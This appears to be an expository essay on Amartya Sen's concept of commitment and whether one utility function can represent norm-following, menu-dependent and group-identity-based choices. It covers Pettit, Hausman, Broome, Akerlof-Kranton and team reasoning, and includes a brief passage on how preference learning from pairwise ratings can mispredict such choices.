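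Economists have found it easy to give up the assumption of self-centred welfare. Osmani, in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, credits this mainly to Gary Becker, who included altruism in a person's utility but still assumed that she maximises it. Cudd mentions Keith Dowding's view that self-centred welfare is still accurate enough for estimating total demand in a market, where individual quirks matter less.

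Giving up the self-welfare goal is a bigger change, because it separates what a person aims at from what is good for her. The fair-minded worker may get satisfaction from doing his share, as many people no doubt do. But Osmani, explaining Sen, points out that people also keep commitments because they think they ought to, and that they sometimes make sacrifices far larger than any satisfaction they could expect in return. An economist could keep the self-welfare goal by assuming that the satisfaction was always large enough, but the only evidence for that satisfaction would be the act it is supposed to explain.

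Writers sometimes disagree about what self-goal choice rules out. Osmani describes a person who satisfies it as guided only by her own welfare, which would mean the fair-minded worker violates it. On Cudd's definition he doesn't, because a person's own goals can include other people's welfare, moral aims or the norms of a group, as long as she has adopted them. The dispute that follows only makes sense on Cudd's definition. Pursuing things other than one's own welfare isn't paradoxical, but it is much harder to see how someone could deliberately act on a goal that isn't hers.

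### Pettit's objection

The philosopher Philip Pettit raised this difficulty in "Construing Sen on Commitment" (2005). He distinguishes goal-modifying commitment, in which a person takes on a new goal, from goal-displacing commitment, in which she acts on something other than her own goals. The fair-minded worker's commitment is goal-modifying, so a utility function that includes fairness as well as money can represent his goals, with 11 for striking and 10 for working. The loyal worker's commitment is goal-displacing. His utilities of 10 for working and 6 for striking are already supposed to include everything he aims at, so nothing can be added to give striking the higher number.

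Pettit has no objection to goal-modifying commitment, but he thinks goal-displacing commitment makes no sense. He argues that when a person acts intentionally, she is trying to bring about some result, even if that result is only the act itself, and she believes that what she does will bring it about. Trying to bring something about means having it as a goal, so whatever a person does intentionally, she does in pursuit of a goal of her own. If she had no such goal, her movement would be a reflex or a twitch.

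Cudd turns this into a dilemma. If the union's vote gets the loyal worker onto the picket line without his wanting anything, then the cause of his conduct is external to him, as if he were hypnotised, and he isn't really acting. If instead he wants to do as the union decided, then doing so is one of his goals, and the commitment has not displaced his goals. He is then much like the fair-minded worker, and his row of the table is missing a number for this goal.

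Sen's *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?* (2005) replies that a person can follow rules of conduct that go beyond the pursuit of her own goals, even when those goals already include concern for others. Living among other people gives her reasons to take their goals into account. Sen's book *The Idea of Justice* (2009) gives an example. An airline passenger is enjoying the sunshine in a window seat when his neighbour asks him to pull down the shade, because the glare makes it hard to play a computer game. The passenger thinks the game is a silly waste of time, but he pulls down the shade.

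It would be odd to say that the passenger has made the neighbour's game his goal. Someone with a goal is usually interested in other ways of achieving it, but this passenger would not offer his charger if the neighbour's battery ran out, and he might be relieved. Pettit could say that the passenger's goal is to be considerate, but people with that goal are presumably glad of an opportunity, and the passenger would have preferred not to be asked. He seems to treat the request as a limit on how he may pursue his own comfort.

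The argument therefore depends on what counts as a goal. If a goal is anything a person is trying to do when she acts on purpose, then Pettit is right, and lowering the shade was the passenger's goal while he was lowering it. But self-goal choice is then true of every possible agent, so an economist who assumes it assumes nothing about how people behave. If a goal is something a person wants to see achieved and would pursue by other means, then self-goal choice is a real claim about how people behave, and the passenger seems to be an exception to it. Sen's claim is defensible in this second sense of "goal". He doesn't need to claim that people act on purpose without trying to do anything.

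A utility function can still fit the passenger's choices. We could assign 5 to keeping the shade up when nobody has asked, 3 to lowering it on request and 2 to refusing. These numbers even fit his wish that the neighbour had not asked. But refusing gets a low number because of a rule he accepts, not because it would frustrate one of his aims. The function would therefore summarise his choices correctly but be a poor guide to his goals.

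A commitment can also be too strict for an expected utility function to represent. The fair-minded worker weighs his commitment against money. If a longer strike reduced his welfare to 4, striking would score only 9, and he would go back to work. Another man might refuse even the smallest chance of breaking a strike, whatever he is paid. He prefers striking with an extra £100 to striking without it, and he prefers either to working with an extra £100. Continuity, one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, requires some gamble between the best and worst of these to be as good to him as striking without the money. But any gamble with a chance of working is worse, and striking with the extra £100 for certain is better, so no expected utility function can represent his preferences. If he ranks all gambles first by the chance of breaking the strike and then by the money, no utility function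 of any kind can represent them, for the same reason that none can represent Debreu's lexicographic ranking. Very few people are that strict, and most strikers would cross a picket line to get an injured child to a doctor.

### Two attempts to rescue goal-displacing commitment

Cudd accepts the dilemma for commitments that a person consciously considers, but tries to show that it doesn't apply to what she calls tacit commitments, which regulate a person's behaviour without her making them explicit. For example, a woman giving directions to a stranger tells him the truth without considering a lie or first setting herself the goal of honesty. If someone pointed out that she had told the truth, she would recognise this as her own standard and could explain why she keeps to it, so nothing external has taken control of her. But honesty was not one of her goals, which were to help the stranger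 and catch her bus.

This fits many ordinary acts of decency, but it fits the worker less well, since the worker has probably thought about little else for a week. Pettit might also reply that goals don't have to be conscious, since a driver can try to stay in her lane without thinking about it. Cudd would then have to answer that a standard for how one does things differs from a goal even when both are unconscious. The airline passenger illustrated much the same point, though he was fully aware of what he was doing.

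In his defence of Sen, part of the *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (2005), Hans Bernhard Schmid concedes most of Pettit's case. He agrees that even the most altruistic person can't pursue another individual's goal without making it her own. But he holds that there are also shared goals, which don't reduce to individual goals. Suppose two people are carrying a piano upstairs. Each has an individual aim, such as keeping her end level, but this aim makes sense only because of what they are doing together. It isn't enough that each of them wants the piano upstairs, because each might want that and hope that somebody else will carry it. If one of them puts her end down halfway and leaves, the other has a complaint against her that he wouldn't have against a passer-by who failed to help.

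The loyal worker looks more intelligible in this light. When he says "we're striking for more pay", he describes an aim that belongs to the workforce, and his standing on the picket line is his part in it. His individual goal of maximising his own welfare has not changed. He acts on a goal, so his conduct is intentional, but the goal is not his alone. (Sen had suggested something similar in 1985, when he wrote about members of a group acting as if on goals that they share.)

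Whether this violates self-goal choice depends on whether "her own goals" includes goals that she has jointly with others. Pettit could include them, and the loyal worker would then satisfy the assumption. But a theorist could no longer predict what a person will do from her individual goals alone, and would also need to know which groups she is acting with. Schmid's defence also doesn't cover every case. The passenger and the man with the computer game are not doing anything together, and boy A would have left the large apple for someone he was hardly cooperating with. In these cases, the better explanation is still that people accept limits on the pursuit of their own goals.

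### Hausman's single ranking

The philosopher Daniel Hausman thinks that much of this trouble comes from allowing too many meanings of "preference". He set out his alternative in "Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference" (2005) and developed it in the book *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012). He agrees with Sen that we can't define preferences by choices and that people's motives are complicated. But he thinks economists should keep a single concept of preference and study the many things that shape it, whereas Sen wants them to recognise several.

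For Hausman, a preference is a total comparative evaluation. It ranks one option against another, taking into account everything the person considers relevant to the choice, including pleasure, money, promises, loyalties and moral rules. After thinking about his wages, his friends, the vote and the unfairness of taking a rise that others went on strike for, the worker ranks striking above working, and that ranking is his preference. His commitment can't conflict with this preference, because the commitment is one of the reasons he has it.

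A preference of this kind differs from a choice. Suppose the worker hears a false rumour that the union has called off the strike, and turns up for his shift. He chooses to work while preferring to strike. His preference explains his actions only in combination with his beliefs, and we can predict that he will leave when someone corrects the false one.

On this view, one ordering per worker is enough to explain the choices of all three workers in the table, since each ranks striking above working once he takes everything into account. Economists can keep the theory of choice and the theory of games, which both require a ranking of options, wherever it came from. They also avoid Pettit's puzzle, because the ranking is the same whether the union's vote gave the loyal worker a new goal or limited how he pursues his old one.

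Peacock stresses that choosing against one's preferences is central to Sen's account of following norms. A person who keeps a rule may naturally say that she would prefer not to. For Hausman, she is using "prefer" in a narrower sense, to mean what she would like if there were no rule. He can accept the conflict she reports, as long as he treats it as a conflict among the considerations that go into her preference. This seems a reasonable way to describe the passenger with his hand on the shade.

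It works less well for the smoker. If she has considered everything and concluded that it would be better not to smoke, her total evaluation favours abstaining, yet she lights a cigarette. If we say that her real evaluation must favour smoking, it is no longer a judgement she would recognise as hers. If we say that it favours abstaining and the craving overcame it, her preference does not explain her choice. So the gap Watson described between what a person judges best and what moves her to act remains. Hausman's ranking can include everything the worker cares about because he, unlike the smoker, acts on his judgement.

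A single ranking that includes everything a person values no longer measures her welfare. Cudd observes that the standard model counts a person's well-being only in so far as she ranks it herself, so anything else that is good or bad for her has no role in explaining what she does. Hausman accepts that preferences and welfare can differ. He thinks a person's preferences can be evidence of what is good for her, but only when she is choosing for her own benefit and judges well what will benefit her. A shopper choosing between two umbrellas may well meet both conditions, but the fair-minded worker does not meet the first. He ranks striking at 11 and not striking at 10, which correctly predicts that he will strike, but his welfare is 6 if he strikes and 10 if he doesn't. The union's hardship officer could recover the 6 from the 11 only by knowing that 5 of the 11 units came from his sense of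 fairness, which his decision to strike doesn't reveal.

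## Rules of conduct and choices that depend on the menu

People keep some commitments by following rules, and some rules depend on what else a person could have chosen. Suppose a guest would enjoy a bigger slice of cake more than a smaller one, but thinks it greedy to take the largest slice on the plate. He takes the small slice if the plate holds only a small and a medium one, but takes the medium slice if there is also a large one.

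These choices make sense to anyone who knows his rule, but otherwise they look confused, because he switches from small to medium when a slice he doesn't take is added. Sen (1993) argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that this difficulty is general, because we cannot tell whether someone's choices are consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

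### Why no ranking of slices fits

The guest chooses the medium slice from the plate of three but not from the plate of two, which breaks a condition that theorists call property α. Under this condition, a person who chooses an option from a menu must also choose it from any smaller menu that still contains it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats Sen's example that if the world champion at some game is Pakistani, he must also be the champion of Pakistan.

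No utility function on slices can fit these choices. Suppose u were such a function. Then:

- from small and medium he takes small, so u(small) > u(medium);
- from small, medium and large he takes medium, so u(medium) > u(small).

No numbers satisfy both lines. A tie would not help, because he is never equally willing to take either slice. His choices are menu-dependent, meaning that his ranking of two options changes with what else is on the menu.

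Someone who only ever offered him two slices at a time would not notice that his choices depend on the menu, and might think he just has a small appetite. He takes small over medium, medium over large, and small over large, so a function that assigns 3 to small, 2 to medium and 1 to large fits every pair.

Other rules of politeness can make a person's choices cyclic even when each menu has only two options. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) describes a case of Sen's in which a host offers a guest two pieces of fruit and will eat whichever one is left. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but politely takes the small apple over the big one.

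A menu can also change a choice by giving the chooser information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a visitor who stays when a friend offers tea but goes home when the friend offers tea or cocaine. He too breaks property α, since he chooses to go home when the menu is longer but not when it is shorter. But he has learned something about the friend from the offer of cocaine, and so about what staying for tea would be like. The cake-eater learns nothing about the medium slice when a large one is added, since the medium slice would taste the same either way.

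A guest who breaks property α can still be maximising. Osmani quotes Sen's point that such a person has "a clear and cogent ordering" for each menu. The guest ranks small above medium on the plate of two, and ranks medium first on the plate of three. He has no single ordering of slices that works for every plate.

### Turning one slice into two options

Theorists usually repair the problem by redescription, which means adding features to the options until a utility function fits again. "Medium, as the largest available" and "medium, not the largest" become different options. Suppose we count the small, medium and large slices as 1, 2 and 3, then subtract 2.5 from whichever slice is the largest on the plate:

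| Option | Utility |
|---|---|
| Medium, not the largest | 2 |
| Small, not the largest | 1 |
| Large, as the largest | 0.5 |
| Medium, as the largest | −0.5 |

On the plate of two, small scores 1 and medium scores −0.5, so he takes small. On the plate of three, medium has the highest score, 2, so he takes medium. These numbers also fit his choices from the other two pairs, as would any deduction greater than 2.

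The guest himself would mention the added feature. Osmani explains a distinction of Sen's that allows outcomes to include it. A culmination outcome is only what a person ends up with, here a slice of a certain size, while a comprehensive outcome also includes how the person came to have it. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, notes that people's preferences may even depend on who chooses. If the host served him the large slice, the guest would probably eat it with pleasure and a clear conscience. The table is therefore correct only for slices that he takes himself.

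Redescription also requires him to rank options that he could never choose between. The medium slice cannot be both the largest and not the largest on the same plate, but its value in the table is 2.5 units higher when it is not the largest. He would probably find this comparison easy to imagine. It also explains why he would be pleased if the host brought out a large slice that he would not take, since the value of his best option would rise from 1 to 2. A dieter afraid of temptation might instead pay to have the extra item taken away.

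### If any feature may be added

The philosopher John Broome raised a problem for this repair in *Weighing Goods* (1991) with the example of a man called Maurice. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone climbing. These preferences form a cycle. The cycle disappears if staying at home after turning down the mountains counts as a different option from staying at home after turning down Rome. Broome's objection is that if options can always be divided this way, any cycle can be removed, and a rule against cyclic preferences no longer rules anything out.

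Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, gives a less sympathetic example. Herb is buying shares and wants only the highest return. He prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen but likes it when the alternative is Renault. He too can remove the cycle by treating one option, Fiat, as two. From best to worst, his ranking is then "Fiat, when the alternative is Renault", Renault, Volkswagen, and "Fiat, when the alternative is Volkswagen".

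The method works for any choices. If we describe every option as "x, taken from menu A", then assign 1 to whatever the person took and 0 to everything she left, her choices maximise utility. A guest who chose slices by no rule would fit such a function as well as the polite guest does. But the function would contain no numbers for a plate he had not yet seen, so we could not use it to predict what he would take. As a claim about choices, the single-utility-function assumption would be true of everyone, because no choices could contradict it.

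Filipović points out that the money-pump argument against Herb, in which a trader could charge him for each swap and bring him back to Fiat, assumes a particular way of describing the options. If Fiat beside Volkswagen is a different option from Fiat beside Renault, Herb has not come back to where he started.

Redescription can still rule out some patterns of choice, however. Suppose we decide in advance that the only features that matter are a slice's size and whether it is the largest. If the large slice on the plate of three is then replaced with an enormous one, the small and medium slices remain the same redescribed options. If the guest took the medium slice from the first plate and the small one from the second, no numbers could fit both choices. The assumption rules nothing out when a theorist may add any feature after seeing what a person chose.

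### Which differences should count

Broome answers by limiting the features to those that matter. On his principle, two outcomes are different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. In another version, people may distinguish any outcomes they like but must be indifferent between two that don't differ in such a way. Either version would stop Herb, who wants only earnings. Having Volkswagen as the alternative does not change what Fiat shares will earn, so he has no good reason to treat Fiat as two options.

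Broome ties justified preferences to goodness, so a feature can justify treating two outcomes as different if it makes one of them better or worse. The polite guest probably meets this standard, because taking the largest slice when others are waiting is inconsiderate. Maurice may also treat the two ways of staying at home as different outcomes, provided that turning down the mountains really would be cowardly.

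This gives the assumption some content again, but it requires Broome to say that some preferences are unjustified however well they fit with a person's others. Many decision theorists would disagree, because they follow David Hume in holding that only combinations of preferences can be irrational. Filipović adds that it is hard to separate justified distinctions from unjustified ones. Maurice might watch a documentary about mountains if he stayed at home, and feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. If feeling silly justifies a distinction, it is unclear why Herb's hatred doesn't. If it doesn't, Maurice may wonder why he should ignore a feeling that matters to him. Manners raise the same difficulty. In one house the largest slice is for somebody else, and in another the cook is hurt if nobody takes it, so whether a difference counts depends on local facts that no axiom includes.

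The philosopher James Dreier proposed a test that leaves more to the person. Maurice can imagine staying at home without having turned down the mountains, and ask himself whether he would prefer that to mountaineering. If he would, his preferences are transitive. Mamou replies with Mauricette, who has the same cycle for a different reason. She prefers skiing to home and Rome to skiing, but she prefers home to Rome because she would be homesick in Rome if she knew she could have stayed at home. Her preferences seem just as reasonable, but she fails the test because the alternative changes what the trip to Rome is like for her, not what staying at home is like. Dreier could test other pairs too, though Filipović objects that Herb might then pass every test and still look irrational.

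Mamou thinks a decision problem should include everything the person considers relevant before anyone applies the axioms, and that a separate theory should judge whether the description is a good one. Filipović replies that Herb does consider the alternative relevant, so his preferences would pass, and would rather stop splitting options and accept that transitivity is not a requirement in every area of life. If so, Maurice may be rational and still have no utility function over home, Rome and mountaineering.

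These proposals conflict partly because people want a utility function for different purposes. A description of Herb's motives should include his odd hatred of Fiat when Volkswagen is also on offer, however foolish it is, if he really has it. Broome's restriction would leave it out, so Mamou's approach suits this purpose better. That approach need not be empty if there is evidence of the hatred besides the choices it is supposed to explain, such as what Herb says about it or what he does when someone offers him Fiat alongside Peugeot. But an adviser using the function to decide what to pursue on Herb's behalf would have good reason to ignore the hatred if she knew he wanted only a high return. Broome's restriction is more plausible for that purpose, because someone has to judge which of Herb's distinctions should count.

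### Keeping the rule outside the function

Instead of splitting the slices, we can leave the guest's ranking alone and state his rule as a limit on what he may take. The numbers for small, medium and large stay at 1, 2 and 3. For any plate A with at least two slices of different sizes:

choice from A = the slice with the highest u in A, once the largest slice in A has been removed

On the plate of two, this rule removes the medium slice and leaves the small one. On the plate of three, it removes the large slice, and medium is the better of the two that remain. A single function on slices is enough, as long as it is combined with the rule. Bossert and Suzumura's *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (2008) formalises this kind of approach. It defines "norm-conditional" rationalisability in response to the widespread belief that the standard theory of choice has difficulty with norms.

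The constraint and the deduction of 2.5 lead to the same choice from every plate so far, but they differ when the plate holds only a small slice and an enormous one of size 4. With the deduction, the enormous slice is worth 1.5 and the small one 1, so the guest takes the enormous slice. With the constraint, he takes the small one however big the other is. Most people's manners are somewhere between the two. They would not break the rule for a slightly bigger slice, but they might if they had not eaten for two days. A larger deduction makes the rule harder to outweigh, and a list of exceptions makes the constraint less rigid, so it may never be possible to tell from choices alone which account is right.

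Stating the rule separately can also produce an empty explanation. If a theorist may invent any constraint, "take nothing except what he actually took" will fit every choice. The constraint needs independent support, such as the guest's own account of his choice or evidence that other people in his circle follow the same rule.

The two accounts are compatible with different versions of the single-utility-function assumption. With redescription, one function can summarise all the guest's choices, and Daniel Hausman would call the resulting ranking the guest's preferences. But this ranking mixes the guest's enjoyment of cake with his dislike of being greedy. Under the constraint, the function on slices does not summarise his choices by itself, since it ranks the large slice first and he never takes it. It is a better guide than the redescribed function to how much he would enjoy each slice.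 The constraint account also fits Sen's idea that people accept limits on the pursuit of their goals. Someone choosing for the guest would need to know both the function and the constraint, because a friend who considered only his enjoyment would fetch him the largest slice and embarrass him.

### Learning from one plate and predicting another

A machine that learned a utility function on slices would do well until the menu changed. The table compares the guest's choices with the predictions of three functions:

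| Plate | What he takes | Slices, learned from pairs | Slices, learned from the plate of three | Size, minus 2.5 if largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, medium | Small | Small | Medium | Small |
| Medium, large | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Small, large | Small | Small | No prediction | Small |
| Small, medium, large | Medium | Small | Medium | Medium |

The function learned from pairs is right every time on the plates it was trained on, so testing it on more pairs would only make its designers more confident. But it fails on the plate of three. This matters because learning from human ratings usually relies on pairs of responses.

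Training on both kinds of plate does not help if the options are still just slices. Suppose the machine is trained equally often on the plate of two and the plate of three, and uses the noisy-choice rule, under which the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. The best fit assigns small and medium the same utility and large a very low one. The machine then predicts that the guest will take small half the time and medium half the time on either plate, although his choice from a given plate never varies.

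The machine can learn the deduction from his choices if it has the feature "largest available". But its designers have to supply that feature or give the machine a way to find it, and the choices in the table also fit other rules. Suppose his rule is really to take no more than his fair share, meaning the average size of the slices on the plate. The averages for the four plates are 1.5, 2.5, 2 and 2, and each time he took the biggest slice that was no larger than the average. Now add a slice of size 4 to the plate of three. If he only avoids the largest slice, he will take the large one, of size 3. If he takes no more than the average, which is now 2.5, he will take the medium one. We could not predict which he would take even from a complete record of his choices among the first three slices.

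The relevant feature may be whether other people are sharing the cake, rather than anything about the plate. If the guest's rule is to leave cake for others, it does not apply when he is alone at home. A machine that had observed him only at parties, and had no information about why he left the largest slice, would keep cutting him thin slices at home.

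## Group identity and reasoning as a member of a group

A worker joins a strike called by his own union but would not stop work for one called by a union at another factory, so his commitment depends on belonging to the group. Belonging might change how much he wants each outcome, for instance by making him feel like a traitor if he keeps working. Or it might leave his wants unchanged but change the question he asks, from what he should do to what the workforce should do. A utility function can easily include the feeling of being a traitor, but it is less clear that it can include the change of question.

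### Identity as a term in the utility function

Akerlof and Kranton (2000), in *Economics and Identity*, add a person's sense of self to the things that give her utility. For a person j,

Uⱼ = Uⱼ(aⱼ, a₋ⱼ, Iⱼ)

Here aⱼ is what she does, a₋ⱼ is what everyone else does, and Iⱼ is her identity, or self-image. The first two terms cover the usual subject matter of economics, such as wages and leisure. Identity has its own formula:

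Iⱼ = Iⱼ(aⱼ, a₋ⱼ; cⱼ, εⱼ, P)

The term cⱼ represents how she sorts people, including herself, into social categories. P represents the prescriptions for each category, which cover how its members should behave and what an ideal member is like. Her own characteristics, εⱼ, may be close to that ideal or far from it. Belonging to a higher-status category can improve her self-image.

The worker's category is "union member", and its prescription is to strike when the union has voted to. If he works anyway, he thinks less of himself. His workmates may shun him, because membership means less to them when a member ignores the vote.

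Akerlof and Kranton build a small game out of these elements, and it fits the strike well. Working is worth 4 more to him than striking before identity comes into it. If he works, each workmate loses 2 in identity and can recover it by shunning him. This costs the workmate 1, so it is worth doing, and it costs the worker 3. What he does depends on how much self-respect he would lose:

| Self-respect lost by working | Net gain from working in secret | Net gain from working openly | What he does |
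|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1 | −4 | Strikes, and would do so even if nobody could find out |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | Strikes, but would work in secret |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | Works and puts up with the shunning |

If the company punished shunning, so that a workmate who did it lost 3 instead of 1, nobody would shun anyone. The man in the second row would then go to work, but the man in the first row would still strike.

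The second man doesn't meet Sen's test for commitment, because he is only avoiding punishment. The first man is harder to classify. Akerlof and Kranton mostly describe the loss of identity as anxiety. If the 5 represents anxiety, he strikes to avoid feeling bad, and his act serves his own welfare. But Akerlof and Kranton also say that people need not be aware of their motives, and the 5 would fit his choices equally well if he struck because he thought it was right.

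The model assigns a number to his loyalty and also shows what could change that number. A campaign that made strike-breaking more shameful would raise both his loss and his workmates'. A promotion to foreman might put him in a category with different prescriptions. Akerlof and Kranton think people can partly choose their categories, and that this may be the most important economic decision they make. Some people do choose this way, but a man who stayed in the union only while it benefited him would lack the loyalty the model is meant to explain.

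### What labels and reminders do

Even a trivial group can change how people treat one another. In the main version of a laboratory experiment, Chen and Li (2009), in *Group Identity and Social Preferences*, sorted participants by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky and let the members of each group chat online. Pairs of participants then made choices that determined how much money each received. Participants who had more than their partner showed 47% more charity when the partner was from their own group rather than the other group, and participants who had less showed 93% less envy. Participants were also 19% more likely to reward a member of their own group for good behaviour and 13% less likely to punish one for bad behaviour.

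"Charity" here is the weight that someone who is ahead gives to the other person's earnings. Suppose a woman with $20 gives a weight of 0.3 to the earnings of an outsider with $2, and 0.7 to her own. She could give up $3 to increase his earnings by $5. Her loss counts as 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 and his gain as 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, so she keeps the money. A 47% increase would raise the weight for a member of her own group to about 0.44. Her loss would then count as about 1.7 and the gain as 2.2, so she would give. One utility function describes her in both cases, as long as it takes her partner's group into account.

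In 2014 the psychologist Daniel Balliet and colleagues pooled about two hundred comparisons of cooperation within and between groups, and confirmed that people favour their own group, though the average effect was modest. The effect was stronger when both partners knew that they shared a group than when only one of them did. If people simply got more utility from helping a fellow member, it should not matter what the fellow member knows. People probably favour their own group partly because they expect its members to treat them well in return.

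A person also belongs to many groups, and may act differently depending on which one she has in mind. In 2014 the economists Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel André Maréchal tested this with 128 employees of a large international bank. Each tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online, with about $20 at stake on each toss. Beforehand, half answered questions about their job and half answered questions about everyday matters, such as how much television they watched. The group asked about everyday matters reported winning 51.6% of their tosses, close to the 50% expected by chance, while the group asked about their job reported winning 58.2%. Since about half the tosses should have been losses, the 58.2% group seems to have reported about 16% of its losing tosses as wins.

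In *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, Cohn (2015) concludes that a significant proportion of bank employees became dishonest when reminded of their professional identity. The same reminder had no such effect on people in other professions. In a commentary, Villeval (2014) lists other possible causes of the dishonesty, including the competitiveness expected of bankers and bankers' beliefs about what colleagues would do, but notes that the researchers' further tests counted against each one. In *Dishonest or professional behavior?*, Stöckl (2015) argues that the data allow an interpretation other than dishonesty.

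In 2019 Zoe Rahwan and colleagues reported that the finding did not extend to other banks. In a similar experiment with several hundred bankers in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region, reminding them of their job did not significantly change how honestly they behaved. The first result may have been due to chance, since 128 people is a small sample for an effect of this size. Or the banks may have different cultures, in which case bankers do not all share one set of prescriptions. Banks that let researchers test their employees' honesty may also be unusual.

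If the original effect was real, it causes a difficulty for a single utility function that Chen and Li's result does not. Chen and Li changed who the partner was, which is a fact about the options. The bankers all faced the same coin tosses for the same money, but only some had been reminded of their profession. A single function could fit both groups only if it included what they had been thinking about a few minutes earlier.

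### When money makes a deal worse

Identity can also affect what a person is willing to trade. In 2007 the psychologist Jeremy Ginges and colleagues published experiments with 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Each participant read about a hypothetical peace deal in which their side gave up something important, which for the settlers was nearly all of the West Bank and Gaza. Some settlers read only that deal, some read a version in which the United States would also pay Israel $1 billion a year for a hundred years, and some read a version in which the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return.

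Nearly half of the settlers thought that Jews should never give up any of the land, whatever the benefits. Among participants who held such a sacred value, the offer of money increased anger and support for violence, while a symbolic concession that was painful for the other side to make reduced both.

A person who merely valued the land very highly would not react to money in this way. If giving up the land were worth −8 to him and the money 2, the deal with money would be worth −6, which is bad but better than the deal without it. Someone who put land absolutely first and used money only to break ties would not react in this way either. He would reject both deals but prefer the one with money.

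Akerlof and Kranton's model can fit the result if the money makes the deal a sale and a prescription forbids selling the land. Subtracting 5 for the sale makes the deal with money worth −11. The other side's concession gives some independent support for this, since it has no monetary value but changes what the deal would mean. However, the numbers are still only a redescription of the result, and the 5 alone is not enough to predict what else the settlers would regard as a sale.

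Ginges and colleagues showed different deals to different people, so they did not observe any one person ranking the deal with money below the deal without it. They also measured anger and support for violence, not how people would vote on a real offer. But in 2010 Morteza Dehghani and colleagues reported a similar backfire effect among a small share of Iranians who treated their country's nuclear programme as sacred, so the effect is not limited to one conflict.

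### A game that identity does not solve

Identity changes what a person wants, but some problems remain even when people want exactly the same things. Two friends have lost each other in a town and can't get in touch. Each can wait at a good café, High, or at a poor one, Low. The first number in each cell is what one friend gets and the second is what the other gets:

| | Other goes to High | Other goes to Low |
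|---|---|---|
| **One goes to High** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **One goes to Low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this game Hi-Lo. Nearly everyone thinks the friends should both choose High, and in experiments the overwhelming majority of players do. But the standard theory of rational choice does not imply that they should, as Gold and Sugden explain in *Theories of Team Agency* (2007). Under that theory, each friend should do whatever is best given what she expects of the other. If she thinks the other will choose High with probability p, High is worth 2p to her and Low is worth 1 − p. She should choose High only if p is more than one third.

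The theory does not determine p. She cannot conclude that the other friend will choose High just because he is rational. High is rational for him only if he expects her to choose it, and she is still deciding whether to do so. If each were sure that the other would go to the poor café, it would be rational for both to go there.

Making the friends care about each other doesn't help. Suppose each counts half of the other's payoff plus her own. The payoffs become 3 each at High, 1.5 each at Low, and 0 if they miss each other, so she should still choose High only if p is more than one third. Concern for fairness doesn't help either, because the friends get equal payoffs in every cell. Gold and Sugden make a similar point about reciprocity. If both friends are at the poor café, each is doing as much for the other as she can, given where the other is.

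Adding an identity term to each person's utility function could make both choose High. If they belonged to a walking club whose members were supposed to go to the best café, and breaking this rule lowered a member's utility by more than 1 through lost self-respect, each would choose High whatever she expected the other to do. But this works only because the rule already specifies High, so it does not explain why High looks right to two strangers who belong to no club.

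### Asking what we should do

Robert Sugden, the economist Michael Bacharach and the philosopher Natalie Gold have developed a different answer, which they call team reasoning. A person who reasons this way asks "what should we do?", works out which combination of acts would be best for the group, and then does her part in it. In Hi-Lo, the best of the four combinations is for both people to go to High, so she goes to High. She doesn't need to calculate p, because she compares what the two of them could do together instead of her own two options.

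Gold and Sugden set out the steps of the argument. Let U measure how well things go for a group S, and let A be a list with one act for each member:

1. I am a member of S.
2. It is common knowledge in S that every member identifies with S.
3. It is common knowledge in S that every member wants U to be as high as possible.
4. It is common knowledge in S that A, and nothing else, makes U as high as possible.

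So I should do my part of A. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A member identifies with the group if she thinks of it as a single agent with a single aim. If she is the only member of S, the argument reduces to ordinary individual reasoning, so Gold and Sugden treat individual and group reasoning as cases of one pattern.

A group's aim need not match any member's taste. Lecture slides by the philosopher Stephen Butterfill quote an example from Sugden in which every member of a group prefers wine bars to pubs, but the group acts on an objective that ranks pubs higher. A club founded to save village pubs might be such a group. But when everyone's interests coincide, as in Hi-Lo or in a lifeboat, the group's ranking is the one its members share.

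### The prisoner's dilemma

In Hi-Lo, a person's interests as an individual and as a member of the pair are the same. In a prisoner's dilemma they conflict:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **One cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **One defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player does better by defecting, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But if both defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Gold and Sugden report that when people play such games once, anonymously and for money, between 40% and 50% typically cooperate.

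If the pair aims for the highest average payoff, mutual cooperation scores 3, one player cooperating alone scores 2.5, and mutual defection scores 1. Team reasoning therefore recommends cooperation. In this game, however, replacing each player's payoff with the average would also lead to cooperation. A player who individually wanted the highest average would cooperate whether the other player cooperated (3 against 2.5) or defected (2.5 against 1).

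Gold and Sugden use different payoffs to separate the two explanations. A player gets 10 for defecting on a cooperator, 8 if both cooperate, 6 if both defect, and 0 for cooperating alone. The players' average payoff is 8 for mutual cooperation, 6 for mutual defection, and 5 when they do different things. A player who individually wants the highest average should now cooperate only if the other does. These payoffs turn the dilemma into a kind of Hi-Lo for her, and she still needs team reasoning, or something like it, to reach 8 instead of 6.

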